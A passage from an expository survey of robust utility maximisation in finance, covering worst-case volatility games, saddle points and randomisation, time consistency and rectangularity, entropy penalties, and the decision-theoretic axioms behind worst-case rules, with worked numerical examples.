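The entries are growth rates in percent a year. Guarding against volatility as well as drift, rather than drift alone, lowers the investor's growth rate by one percentage point if the reference model is right and raises it by 0.4 points in the worst case.

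The result extends beyond one stock. *Robust Utility Maximization with Lévy Processes* lets the drift, the variance and the jumps vary randomly over time within a fixed set. If that set is convex and compact, an investor with log or power utility has a saddle point under mild conditions. Her best strategy holds constant fractions, and the worst model has constant coefficients. For log utility, growth rates add up over time, so whatever is worst at one instant is worst throughout. Suppose the stock may double overnight up to once a century on average, and the model chooser must keep the average return unchanged. The worst case has the most frequent doublings, because they add risk without adding return, and the robust holding falls from 0.64 to 0.58. Criens and Niemann (2022), in *Robust utility maximization with nonlinear continuous semimartingales*, treat sets that change with time and with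 the price history. They prove a duality theorem and study when optimal portfolios exist for log, exponential and power utility.

An investor who observes prices continuously can do better without losing her guarantee. In the solution of Matoussi and colleagues for log utility, her holding depends on the current volatility s, which she can infer from those prices. Here she would hold 0.04/s² instead of a fixed 0.64. Both rules guarantee 1.28%, but if the volatility turns out to be 15% and the excess return 4%, the adaptive rule earns 3.6% a year and the fixed one 2.1%.

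A penalty can replace the band. In *Robust utility maximization under model uncertainty via a penalization approach*, Guo, Langrené and colleagues (2019) let the market choose any covariance matrix from a very large convex set, with a convex penalty for unrealistic choices, and prove that the game has a value. For example, suppose the log investor knows that b is 6%, and the model chooser's penalty is 12.5 times the squared difference between the variance it chooses and 0.04. At the saddle point she holds w = 1 and the variance is 0.06, a volatility of 24.5%. The worst-case variance exceeds 0.04 by an amount proportional to the square of her holding, so it is lower when her position is smaller.

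### When higher volatility helps

The saddle points above rely on volatility being bad for the investor, but sometimes she benefits from it. Matoussi and colleagues give an investor with exponential utility a side payment equal to the square of the noise in the market. Higher volatility raises the expected payment but reduces what she can earn from the stock. The example, which they say has no real financial significance, shows that the worst variance can lie between the ends of its band. Here it is proportional to the drift.

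Competition between fund managers gives a more realistic case. *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (Du, Liang and Wu, 2026) studies investors who want to beat the average of their peers. Suppose a manager holds $100 of a stock that moves with market-wide noise and has a volatility between 15% and 25%. One unit of noise then moves her wealth by $15 to $25. If it moves the peer average by $24, the gap between the two moves is $9 at the lowest volatility and $1 at the highest. The lowest volatility is worse for her, since a calm stock leaves her behind when the others gain. If everybody holds the same stock, the highest volatility is again the worst, because volatility scales her position and the average alike.

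Du and colleagues construct an equilibrium under explicit conditions. One requirement is that all investors in the same stock face the same worst-case coefficients, since the stock has only one volatility. The protection is weaker than in the game with one investor, because each stock's coefficients are the worst given those of the other stocks, not the worst for all stocks jointly.

### How the saddle point disappears

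An untraded economic factor can have the same effect as the peer average. Suppose the investor's future opportunities depend on business conditions, which she cannot trade. If the stock's noise correlates with those conditions, the stock is a partial hedge. The covariance between the stock and the factor is proportional to the volatility σ, while the penalty for risk is proportional to σ². When the model chooser changes σ, both terms therefore change, with opposite effects on the investor's objective.

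Let π be the amount in the stock, and suppose that at some instant the part of the Hamiltonian that the players control is

−½σ²π² + σπ + π, with σ between 1 and 3.

The first term is the penalty for risk, the second the value of the hedge and the third the expected return. The units are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. For a fixed π this is a parabola in σ that opens downwards, so the worst volatility is either 1 or 3. If π is between 0 and 0.5, the worst is 1, because a less volatile stock is a poorer hedge. If π is above 0.5, the worst is 3, because the higher volatility adds more to the risk penalty than to the value of the hedge.

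| Amount π | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.444 | 0.790 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.75 | 1.219 | 1.125 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 2.000 | −2.000 | −10.000 | −10.000 |
| Best result for this σ | 2.000 | 1.125 | 0.889 | |

The investor can guarantee herself at most 0.875, by choosing π = 0.5. If the model chooser commits to a single volatility first, the best choice is σ = 3, which limits her to 0.889. The lower and upper values differ by 0.014, so the Isaacs condition fails and the game has no value even over a single instant. In Buckdahn's pursuit game the condition held, and the difficulty came from what the players could observe.

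If the volatility is 3, the investor's best choice is π = 0.444, but with that choice she does worse under σ = 1 than under σ = 3. If the volatility is 1, her best choice is π = 2, but with that choice she does much worse under σ = 3. Her robust choice of π = 0.5 is the best reply only to σ = 2.73. That volatility is not her worst case, because she would earn 0.933 under it, which is more than she would earn under some other volatilities in the band.

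### Randomising the volatility

In the 2×2 table discussed earlier, the investor closed the gap by tossing a coin. Here her payoff is concave in π, so she gains nothing by randomising. The model chooser does. Suppose it plays σ = 3 with probability ¾ and σ = 1 with probability ¼. The average of σ is 2.5 and the average of σ² is 7, so the investor's payoff is

−3.5π² + 3.5π,

which peaks at π = 0.5 with the value 0.875. Against π = 0.5, the volatilities 1 and 3 both give 0.875 and those in between give more, so the mixture is a best reply. The game now has a saddle point and its value is 0.875.

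At π = 0.5, the investor's payoff rises with π at a rate of 1.5 if the volatility is 1 and falls at a rate of 0.5 if it is 3. With probabilities of ¼ and ¾, the two slopes cancel, so she has no incentive to hold more or less.

Tevzadze, Toronjadze and Uzunashvili (2013), in *Robust utility maximization for a diffusion market model with misspecified coefficients*, turn this idea into a method for the whole investment period. Their market has a bank account, a stock whose drift and volatility each lie in an interval, and an untraded factor with known behaviour. They proceed in four steps:

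1. They let the model chooser pick a probability distribution over pairs of drift and volatility at each instant. The Hamiltonian is linear in that distribution and concave in the investor's holding, so a minimax theorem of von Neumann's type gives a saddle point at every instant, and the Isaacs condition holds.
2. They find the worst distribution. It needs only one drift, and its volatility takes at most two values, the lowest and the highest.
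3. They substitute it into the HJBI equation and prove, for power and exponential utility, that the equation has a smooth solution.
4. They prove a verification theorem. The solution is the value of the game, and the investor's part of the saddle point is a robust strategy for the original problem, in which the model chooser may not randomise.

For power utility with risk aversion gamma, the fraction of wealth in the stock is

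w = (b + rho·m·u)/(gamma·v).

Here b is the worst excess return, rho is the correlation between the stock and the factor, and u is the rate at which the logarithm of the value's magnitude changes with the factor. The average volatility m and average variance v are calculated under the worst distribution. In the instantaneous example, the same calculation gives (1 + 2.5)/7 = 0.5.

Mixing is not always necessary. Multiply the hedging term by a number h, so that the payoff becomes −½σ²π² + hσπ + π. The characterisation of the worst distribution in the earlier paper by Tevzadze and Toronjadze gives five cases:

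| Strength of the hedge h | Worst volatility | Investor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | A mixture of 1 and 3 | Short |
| −2 to −1 | 1 | Short |
| −1 to −1/3 | −1/h | None |
| −1/3 to 2/3 | 3 | Long |
| Above 2/3 | A mixture of 1 and 3 | Long |

When h is near zero, the game resembles the easy case and high volatility is worst for the investor. In the middle row, the model chooser can pick a volatility at which the expected return and the hedge cancel, so the investor holds no stock. The game loses its saddle point only when the hedging motive is strong enough. With one stock, constant coefficients and no factor, h is zero, so this loss never occurs.

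The gap can also be much wider than 0.014. Tevzadze and colleagues open with a trader who must match a random payoff using a stock with no drift and an unknown volatility. Suppose the payoff rises by $10 for each unit of the noise that drives the stock. If the trader knew that the volatility was 20%, she would hold $50 of stock and match the payoff exactly. If it may be anywhere from 15% to 25%, holding $50 is still her best choice, but her position may gain as little as $7.50 or as much as $12.50 per unit of noise, an error of $2.50 at either extreme. Yet if the model chooser had to announce a single volatility first, her error would be zero. The model chooser can hold her to the $2.50 error by choosing at random, with probability 3/8 for 25% and 5/8 for 15%. According to *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time* (2013), unknown volatility makes a market incomplete and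 in general rules out perfect hedging, and this example illustrates why.

### Why the investor's guarantee does not change

Letting the model chooser randomise over volatilities does not change the lower value, which is the investor's guarantee. Once she has fixed her strategy, her result under a mixture is an average of her results under the volatilities in it, and an average cannot be below its smallest term. The worst mixture is therefore exactly as bad for her as the worst single volatility. Randomising helps only a model chooser who has to commit first, so it lowers the upper value from 0.889 to 0.875.

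The investor could have found π = 0.5 by solving the max-min problem directly, but the mixture makes the calculation easier. She can find the worst distribution first and then apply the ordinary formula for a known market, instead of searching at every instant and in every state for the point where two curves cross. The mixture also gives a proof that π = 0.5 is optimal, because no strategy can beat 0.875 against it.

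### Mixed strategies in continuous time

To model players who randomise at every instant, Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2014), in *Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games Without Isaacs Condition*, divide the period into short intervals. At the start of each interval, both players draw random numbers, independently of each other and of the market noise, and base their actions on them. Each player learns the other's draw only when the interval ends. As the intervals shrink, the lower and upper values converge to the same function, which is the only viscosity solution of an HJBI equation in which the players choose distributions instead of actions. Ciccarella and Russo remark that, as far as they know, every proof that such a game has a value assumes the Isaacs condition in some form. Randomisation makes the condition hold automatically, because the averaged Hamiltonian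 is linear in each player's distribution.

Sîrbu (2014), in *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing and values of zero-sum games*, randomises without a grid. At a finite number of times, each player chooses a distribution over actions based on the state's path so far, then samples from it afresh at every instant until the next choice. Over any short stretch the samples average out, so only the average drift and the average variance affect the state. The game has a value, and both players have strategies that come as close to a saddle point as desired. His class of strategies contains no exact saddle point, because it includes only strategies under which the state equation has exactly one solution.

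This averaging explains what a mixture means when nobody chooses the model. A stock that spends ¾ of every short stretch at volatility 3 and ¼ at volatility 1 behaves like a stock with a constant variance of 7, or a volatility of about 2.65. Its covariance with the factor uses the average volatility, 2.5, so its correlation with the factor is 2.5/2.65, or about 0.945, times what the investor assumed. The worst-case model is therefore an ordinary model with one volatility and a correlation about 5% weaker. That model is not on her list, but models on the list that switch quickly enough between the two volatilities come arbitrarily close to it.

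Tevzadze and Toronjadze also allow a reading without a switching rule, in which the true volatility may depend on information the investor lacks and the mixture is its distribution given what she knows. Under either reading, she must not know the volatility when she trades. If it moved slowly enough for her to infer it from recent prices, she could adjust her holding to it and earn at least 0.889.

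## How often the model may change

In the HJBI equation, the model chooser can pick a new model at every instant, whatever it picked before. Many investors instead believe that the drift is constant and doubt only their estimate of it, so the model chooser should have to pick the drift once and keep it. The two assumptions give the same portfolio for an investor who always holds the stock, but very different portfolios for one who would sometimes sell it short.

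### One choice or two

Suppose a stock with a volatility of 20% returns either 6% a year more than the bank or 6% a year less, and the excess return is the same in two successive periods of 25 years. A log investor sets her holding at the start of each period. She has no reason to bet either way at first, so she keeps her wealth in the bank for the first period and watches prices. Her estimate of the excess return then has a standard error of 4 points and the right sign with probability 93%. For the second period, she holds 1.3 times her wealth in the stock if the estimate is positive and sells short the same amount if it is negative.

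When the sign is right, her wealth grows 4.4% a year faster than it would in the bank, and when it is wrong, 11.2% slower. The average is 3.4% whichever drift is true, so the rule guarantees her 3.4% a year in the second period. (Betting more when the evidence is stronger raises this only to 3.6%.)

Now let the model chooser pick again after 25 years. The drift may then switch, and the second drift may even depend on the prices of the first period. The table shows growth in the second period, in percent a year above the bank rate:

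| Holding in the second period | Same drift twice | Drift switches | Drift always against her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 long or short, by the sign of the estimate | 3.4 | −10.1 | −11.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The investor's best guarantee is now zero, because in the worst case past prices don't help her predict the next drift, and every long or short position loses money under some model.

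An investor whose position never changes sign loses nothing when the model is allowed to switch between periods. If the excess return is either 4% or 8%, the log investor holds w = 1 and guarantees herself 2% a year. The worst model for her has an excess return of 4% in both periods, and that model was already allowed without switching.

### A plan she would abandon

When the second period begins, the investor with the 3.4% guarantee still considers two models, which put the second drift at +6% and −6% whatever happened in the first 25 years. If she updates each model by Bayes' rule and applies the worst-case criterion again, every position has a negative worst case, so she keeps her money in the bank instead of following the plan that was best at the start.

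Economists call a plan time-consistent if the investor still wants to follow it at every later date. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 which model sets make worst-case plans time-consistent, and named the property rectangularity. A model set is rectangular if combining one member's first-period probabilities with other members' probabilities for what follows always gives a model already in the set, even if a different member is used after each price history. *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures* (2020) describes this as closure under pasting. A set with a single model is always rectangular, because pasting that model's parts together gives back the same model.

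For a rectangular set, the worst case can be computed in two steps:

min over P of E_P[U] = min over P of E_P[ min over R of E_R[U | prices so far] ].

For any set of models, the left side is at least as large as the right, because a single model chosen for the whole period can be no worse for the investor than separate choices at each stage. For the investor's rule in the example, the left side is 3.4 and the right side is −11.2. If the set is rectangular, the two sides are equal, because combining the separate choices gives a model in the set.

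The investor's optimal plan is therefore time-consistent. Suppose that after some price history she found a continuation with a better worst case than the one she had planned. Switching to it would raise the inner minimum for that history and leave the others unchanged. If every model gives the history a positive probability, the outer minimum would rise too, so the original plan could not have been optimal at the start.

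The bound |phi| ≤ a gives a rectangular set, since a distortion that switches from one permitted path to another at some date still satisfies the bound. The derivation of the HJBI equation relied on this property for its assumption that the players always face the same game with a little less time left.

An investor can make any set rectangular by adding every model that pasting produces. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls this larger set the rectangular hull and notes that it leaves the updated beliefs unchanged. In the example, the investor considers drifts of +6% and −6% at year 25 and holds nothing, with or without the switching models. The larger set only changes how she judges the plan at the start, leading her to give up a strategy that she would not have carried out anyway. If she could commit to the plan, for instance by signing a contract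 with a fund manager, she would do better to keep the smaller set.

Rectangularity also depends on what the investor will learn and when. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) compares two information structures, using beliefs about an unknown parameter together with the data it generates. If every observation is possible under every parameter value, a set of such beliefs can be rectangular for both structures only if the investor starts with a single prior. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) constructs a game in which rectangular beliefs about an opponent do not restore time consistency. Two investors who have the same doubts but see different news may therefore need different model sets.

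### The dispute over entropy balls

Epstein and Schneider object that the relative-entropy ball is not rectangular, because pasting together two models in the ball can produce one outside it. In a ball of radius 0.28 over 25 years, one model uses all the allowed entropy in the first year, with phi = −0.75, and another uses all of it in the second. A model that follows the first in year one and the second in year two has relative entropy 0.56, which exceeds the radius.

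Enlarging the entropy ball to its rectangular hull makes the set too large to be useful. Divide the possible price histories of the first year into 100 equally likely groups. If a model distorts the drift only after one group, the entropy of that distortion is weighted by 1/100, so it can reach 28 units over the remaining 24 years. This allows phi = −1.53, or an excess return of about −25%. The hull also contains the model made by pasting these 100 models together, which has that excess return after every first-year history. With more groups the drift can be made as low as one likes, so an investor who used the hull would never hold the stock.

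Hansen and Sargent accept that the ball is not rectangular but deny that their investor would abandon her plan. Their 2006 paper with Gauhar Turmuhambetova and Noah Williams treats the unused part of the entropy budget as an additional state variable. At a later date, the investor considers only the models that the model chooser can still reach with the remaining entropy, rather than every model in the original ball conditioned on what she has seen. Under that constraint, her original plan remains the best one.

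In the running example, the radius is 0.125 over 25 years and the log investor holds w = 1. With five years left, an even spread leaves 0.025 of the budget, which still allows phi = −0.1, so she still holds 1. If she instead allowed the model chooser the full 0.125 again at that point, phi could be −0.22 and she would cut her holding to 0.38. With less than 2.8 years left, she would sell everything.

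A drawback of Hansen and Sargent's approach is that the budget remaining after a given history depends on how the model chooser divided the total among all histories, including those that never occurred. The investor's present choice can therefore depend on events that she now knows did not happen, which Epstein and Schneider's approach rules out.

The fixed entropy penalty avoids the dispute. Let V_t be the investor's penalised worst case from date t onwards, given the prices so far. Then

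−theta × ln E_0[ exp(−U/theta) ] = −theta × ln E_0[ exp(−V_t/theta) ],

so she judges the future by the same formula at every date and has no reason to change her plan. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) generalises rectangularity to a relation of this kind between value today and value one period ahead. Among the preferences it studies, the relation is necessary and sufficient for time consistency. Since a suitable theta leads to the same strategy as the ball, the two sides disagree less about what the investor should do than about which preferences justify it.

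### What learning does

If the drift never changes, the investor gradually learns it from prices, and ambiguity shrinks because every prior is updated with the same data. Suppose the investor has a set of normal priors for the excess return, each with a standard deviation of 4 points and with means from 4% to 8%. Each prior carries as much information as 25 years of prices. After 25 years of observed prices, each prior has half the weight in its own updated estimate, so the estimates span 2 points instead of 4. After 75 years they span 1 point.

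Learning has no value under the constant bound a, because the model chooser can pick a drift tomorrow that is unrelated to yesterday's. Learning can still have value with a rectangular set if the permitted range of drifts at each date depends on the prices so far. The moving bound of Liang and colleagues has this property because it is centred on the investor's current estimate.

A constant bound makes more sense if the drift changes over time. Suppose the excess return follows a random walk whose yearly changes have a standard deviation of one percentage point. New prices then add information about the drift while old prices become less relevant. The standard error of the best estimate settles where these two effects balance, at √(0.20 × 0.01), or about 4.5 points, and even a very long record can't reduce it below that level. An investor who allows for one such standard error therefore uses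 a constant bound of a = 0.22.

### Limits that cover the whole period

Blanchet and colleagues give up time consistency to avoid the pessimism that results when the model chooser renews its power at every instant. In the running example, an entropy radius of 0.125 for the whole 25 years lowers the excess return to 4%, but the same radius every year would allow phi = −0.5 throughout, and the investor would hold no stock.

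In the game studied by Blanchet and colleagues, the model chooser can alter the investor's prior for a constant drift only once. They prove that max-min equals min-max, so the investor can find the worst prior first and then use a known formula for the best portfolio under that prior when she learns from prices. For a small Wasserstein ball, the worst prior moves each possible drift a short way in the direction that hurts her most. She solves the problem once, at the start, and follows the resulting rule, which still lets her learn as prices arrive. She has to commit to this rule because the worst-case criterion, applied again later, might recommend something else.

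In tests on simulated prices of 20 stocks with drifts that rise and fall over time, the method had a higher average Sharpe ratio over 100 simulations than a rectangular benchmark in all eight settings, for example 0.87 against 0.53. Its average exceeded that of an ordinary Bayesian investor by at most 0.02, and in six of the eight settings a simpler robust method that rebalances only every two to four trading days did better than the method. In a test on S&P 500 stocks traded from January 2022, using random samples of 20 stocks and five years of earlier data, the method had a higher average Sharpe ratio than all three alternatives. The simpler robust method gave steadier results in this test, where it rebalanced monthly and could not borrow or sell short.

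The comparison with the rectangular benchmark does little to show whether the benchmark is too pessimistic. Blanchet and colleagues gave it the radius they had calibrated for their own method, which they acknowledge is not the best radius for the benchmark. In a separate simulation, the benchmark did worse with every increase in the radius. The benchmark also borrowed heavily, with positions averaging about 13 times wealth, against 5 times for the new method, whereas too much caution would have led to smaller positions.

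The model chooser may also be free to change the model at any instant but limited in the long run. In *Stochastic factors can matter*, Binkert, Itkin and colleagues (2026) study pairs trading, in which an investor bets that the gap between two related prices will return to its usual range. The investor knows the gap's volatility and the share of time it spends at each level in the long run, but its drift may be anything at any moment. Strategies whose positions are the slope of a certain kind of fixed function of the current state earn the same long-run growth under every permitted model. Binkert and colleagues find the best of these strategies and prove that no other strategy guarantees higher long-run growth.

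In the simplest case, with no other variables, suppose the gap is normally distributed in the long run, with a standard deviation equal to its yearly volatility. The best strategy is short when the gap is wide and long when it is narrow, and it guarantees growth of 12.5% a year above the bank rate. This is possible because a model chooser that kept pushing the gap against the investor would break the limit on the gap's long-run distribution.

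The main result concerns a factor that influences prices, such as volatility. An earlier study that also left the factor's drift uncertain found that the robust strategy ignores the factor. If the investor knows how the factor moves, the robust strategy uses it and her wealth grows faster. But if she is wrong about how it moves, she can do worse than if she had ignored it.

### One distortion for trading and learning

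Prices determine both the investor's profits and her estimate of the drift, so a wrong model of prices damages both. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (Au, 2026) lets the model chooser distort the probabilities of observed price paths for a fixed entropy penalty. The investor starts with a normal prior for the Sharpe ratio, keeps updating it as if the reference model were right, and trades to minimise the expected squared difference between her final wealth and a target.

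Every payoff that depends on observed prices can be replicated in this market, which allows an exact solution. The robust investor takes a smaller position than the ordinary Bayesian investor, on the same side. Close to the final date, it is the ordinary position divided by 1 + 2g²/theta, where g is the distance from the target. The ordinary investor bets more the further she falls behind the target, while the robust investor's position first grows with g and then shrinks towards zero. At the saddle point, the model chooser moves the drift towards zero but never past it.

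Au also finds that learning does not always protect the ordinary strategy. If the investor treats a nonzero drift as known, the strategy's worst-case cost is infinite however large the penalty. A normal prior makes the cost finite, but a prior with the same mean and variance that puts even odds on Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 does not. For a prior with finitely many values, the cost is finite exactly when zero lies between the lowest and the highest. The ordinary investor misses her target by the most on paths that fit a driftless model much better than her own, such as a long fall in prices when she has ruled out negative drifts.

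With a fixed target, the plan is time-consistent, as the recursion for the entropy penalty suggests. An investor who also chooses the target, by trading off the mean of her wealth against its variance, must set it at the start and keep to it. The variance makes this commitment necessary, even without model uncertainty. Au's results are theoretical, with numerical illustrations, and assume unlimited borrowing and short selling.

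### Doubt that does not fade

A model set in which the drift or volatility never changes has another weakness, which appears when the real market changes. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies trading rules that neural networks learn from simulated prices. A common way to make such a rule robust is to draw the unknown parameter at random for each simulated path and hide it from the network. But if the parameter stays fixed along the path, the network learns to infer it and adapts its trades to the estimate, and its uncertainty about the parameter can, on average, only fall over time. The paper's setup has no opponent who picks the worst model, so the robustness comes entirely from the random draws.

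They propose that the amount of uncertainty should not depend systematically on how long the problem has been running, a condition they call stationary ambiguity. In their main version, the hidden parameter has a 1% chance each day of being redrawn from the same distribution. They also feed the network prices for a while before it starts to trade. The condition is not sufficient by itself, because it also holds when the history is infinitely long and the parameter never changes, in which case uncertainty is always zero.

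They trained networks both ways to hedge options under an unknown volatility, an unknown correlation between a stock's price and its volatility, and an unknown covariance between two stocks. Each network was then given prices for 64 days under one parameter value and hedged for 64 days under another. After large changes, the networks trained on a fixed parameter did much worse. In the volatility problem, their risk score (lower is better) was 16.4 in the least favourable case, against 14.9 for the others. Where they had their largest advantage, they scored 5.4 against 5.9. On ordinary simulated paths the two kinds differed by no more than 0.04, so an average over simulations would not have shown the weakness.

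The market test used the stocks that were in the S&P 100 at the end of 2015. Mueller and colleagues fitted the distribution of volatility to prices from 2006 to 2015 and hedged ten kinds of option payoff from 2016 to 2025. For four simple payoffs, all methods performed about equally, though the fixed-parameter network did slightly better. For the other six, the network trained under stationary ambiguity had the lowest risk. In the 10% of periods when volatility changed most, this network was again the best overall. In those periods, a standard formula that weights recent prices more heavily also beat the fixed-parameter network on five of the ten payoffs.

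The fixed-parameter network might have done better with frequent retraining, but Mueller and colleagues did not test this because it would have required a new network for each stock each day. They expect retraining would narrow the gap but not close it, since each new network would still trade as if volatility were going to stay at its current level.

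## Worst-case utility and decisions under deep uncertainty

The games so far assume an investor who ranks strategies by their worst expected utility, sometimes with a penalty on unlikely models. Decision theorists debate whether a sensible person would choose this way, and the debate goes back to Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example of uncertainty, one of the matters about which "we simply do not know."

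Probabilities can be hard to estimate precisely even with plenty of data. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, used five websites to find the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imaginary couple, both 70-year-old smokers. The results ranged from 25% to 53% for the man and from 11% to 27% for the woman.

Most economists follow Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Gilboa and Marinacci reply that the axioms do not determine which probabilities she should adopt, and that she may reasonably hesitate to base an important decision on arbitrary ones. She can rarely derive the probabilities from symmetry. If she gives a 50% chance to warming of at least four degrees because she knows nothing about it, she has the same reason to give 50%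 to warming of at least five.

### Ellsberg's urn

One of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person can bet $100 on red or on black. She can also choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
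| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Many people prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The second pair of bets adds the same $100 prize for yellow to each bet in the first pair, so a person who thinks red is more likely than black should also prefer "red or yellow". Savage called the idea behind this argument the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people violate Savage's axioms deliberately and that a simple decision rule can describe what they do. Ranking the bets by their lowest expected payoffs in the table reproduces both choices.

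The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a worst-case rule, maximin, in 1950. Applied directly to outcomes, it ranks Ellsberg's bets equally, because each pays nothing for some colour. It would also keep every investor out of the stock market, since any holding of stock can lose money. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz suggested that the decision maker instead take the minimum over a set of probability distributions, as robust investment does.

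### The axioms behind the worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which patterns of choice this rule describes. In their theory a person chooses among acts, where an act assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world, such as each colour of ball. They make six assumptions:

1. She can compare any two acts, and if she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
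2. If she mixes two acts with the same sure prospect, in the same proportions, her ranking of them does not change (certainty-independence).
3. A small enough change in the proportions of a mixture does not reverse a strict preference.
4. If one act gives a result at least as good as another in every state, she likes it at least as much.
5. If she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either (uncertainty aversion).
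6. She is not indifferent between all acts.

Expected utility requires a stronger version of certainty-independence, in which the ranking of two acts survives mixing both with any third act. Ellsberg's urn shows why a cautious person might reject it. A $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of zero. If she stakes half on each, she wins $50 whenever the ball is not red, so she expects about $33 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The two uncertain bets hedge each other, which a sure payoff cannot do.

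Her choices satisfy the six axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of models such that she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. Only one such set fits her choices. If hedging never helps her, the set contains a single model and she maximises expected utility under that model.

The proof builds the set of models from her choices. Let I(f) be the sure level of utility that she finds as good as the act f. By the axioms, adding a sure amount of utility to f adds the same amount to I(f), doubling the utilities in f doubles I(f), and I(f + g) is at least I(f) + I(g). For each act f, a separating-hyperplane argument gives a model under which the expected utility of f is exactly I(f) and that of every other act g is at least I(g). Gilboa and Schmeidler collect these models into a set. Every model in the set gives f an expected utility of at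 least I(f), and at least one gives exactly I(f), so I(f) is the minimum expected utility of f over the set.

Penalties need a weaker axiom. Under certainty-independence, the price a person would pay to avoid ambiguity grows in proportion to the stake. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, let it grow faster. In their version, her ranking must survive a change in the sure prospect that she mixes in, but it may change with the proportions of the mixture. She then ranks acts by

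min over models P of [ E_P U + c(P) ],

where c is a convex penalty whose lowest value is zero. If c is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, this is the rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. If c is theta times relative entropy, it is the penalised game.

The two axioms have different implications for the investor's portfolio. A bound on phi can keep her out of the market when the excess return is positive, but an entropy penalty cannot.

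An observer could in principle recover the penalty c(P) from her choices. It is the largest amount, over all acts, by which the sure utility she finds as good as the act exceeds the act's expected utility under P. With theta = 2, she values the earlier bet, which adds or subtracts 0.2 of utility, at −0.010. If her chance of winning is 45%, the bet's expected utility is −0.020, so the penalty on that model is at least 0.010, which is also theta times the model's relative entropy. Strzalecki found the axioms that single out the entropy penalty and linked theta to choices that an experimenter can observe.

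### What the set of models means

By these theorems, a person who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she had a set of models in mind, but the set need not contain everything she thinks possible. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of someone who bets on a coin as if heads had probability one half. She may know that the coin is fair, or she may know nothing about it and not mind the ambiguity. The set depends on both her information and her attitude to ambiguity, and her bets alone do not show the effect of each. Gilboa and Marinacci also describe a theory by Thibault Gajdos and colleagues, in which a person who knows only that the true probabilities lie in some set may act on a smaller one.

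An investor could also choose a narrower set of models than her evidence allows. Twenty-five years of prices put the excess return between 2% and 10%, within one standard error, yet she might invest as if it lay between 4% and 8%. Narrowing the set partly by taste makes the worst-case rule less pessimistic, but the guarantee holds only if the true model lies in the set, and taste is no reason to think it does. If she instead includes every model her evidence allows, as Wald's reading of the rule suggests, the guarantee is better supported but the rule is more extreme.

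The phrase "the true model" is also open to doubt. Föllmer and Schied recall that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that probability exists only as the odds at which someone will bet. They suggest that he would have questioned whether an event such as a particular government bond not defaulting has an objective probability. If an investor agrees with him, the set of models can only describe how she chooses.

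### What deep uncertainty adds

Policy analysts use a broader idea than ambiguity. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, written at the research organisation RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future are related;
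2. the probability distributions for the important variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The investment game is best suited to problems with unknown probabilities. It does not assume a single distribution, but it does require a reference model and a known bound on how far the truth may lie from that model. Two advisers who disagree about the 6% estimate or the bound would have to resolve their disagreement before they could play the game.

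The robust investment game takes the relationships mostly as known. Prices follow a stochastic differential equation, and the investor can trade at any moment without affecting them. Adding unknown volatility or jumps expands the set of models but keeps this framework.

It also assumes one agreed utility function. This is reasonable for a person investing her own money, but the trustees of a pension fund may disagree about which function to use. With a bound of 0.1, a trustee with log utility wants w = 1 and one with gamma = 3 wants w = 1/3. If they rate each portfolio by the lower of their two equivalent certain returns, they choose w = 1/3, as the more risk-averse trustee wants, because her figure is always the lower one.

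### Pessimism, the choice of set and models outside it

Gilboa and Marinacci ask why a decision maker should assume that nature will pick a probability "as if to spite" her, and call this attitude almost paranoid. None of the axioms involves a hostile nature, and Sîrbu's theorem shows that the worst case can arise by chance. The growth lost to pessimism depends on the width of the set. If her estimate is right, the log investor gives up half a point of growth a year with a bound of 0.1. With a bound of 0.3 she holds no stock and gives up all 4.5 points, although her best estimate is that stocks beat the bank by 6%.

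The bound a is the hardest thing for the investor to choose. She holds a fraction 1.5 − 5a of her wealth in the stock, so raising a by 0.1 lowers that fraction by 0.5. An investor who averages over models has a similar problem in choosing a prior, but the prior matters less as data accumulate, while a constant bound never tightens.

The set may also exclude the true model. Suppose the excess return is really −1%. This is outside the band from 4% to 8%, but it is 1.75 standard errors below the estimate, so 25 years of prices do not rule it out. The investor's growth rate is then 3% a year below the bank rate at the robust holding, w = 1, and 6% below at w = 1.5. The robust holding does better here, but nothing guaranteed that it would.

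A model's form can be wrong as well as its parameters. Cont recalls that in 1997 the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that it had lost $83 million because its own pricing model had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate swaps and options.

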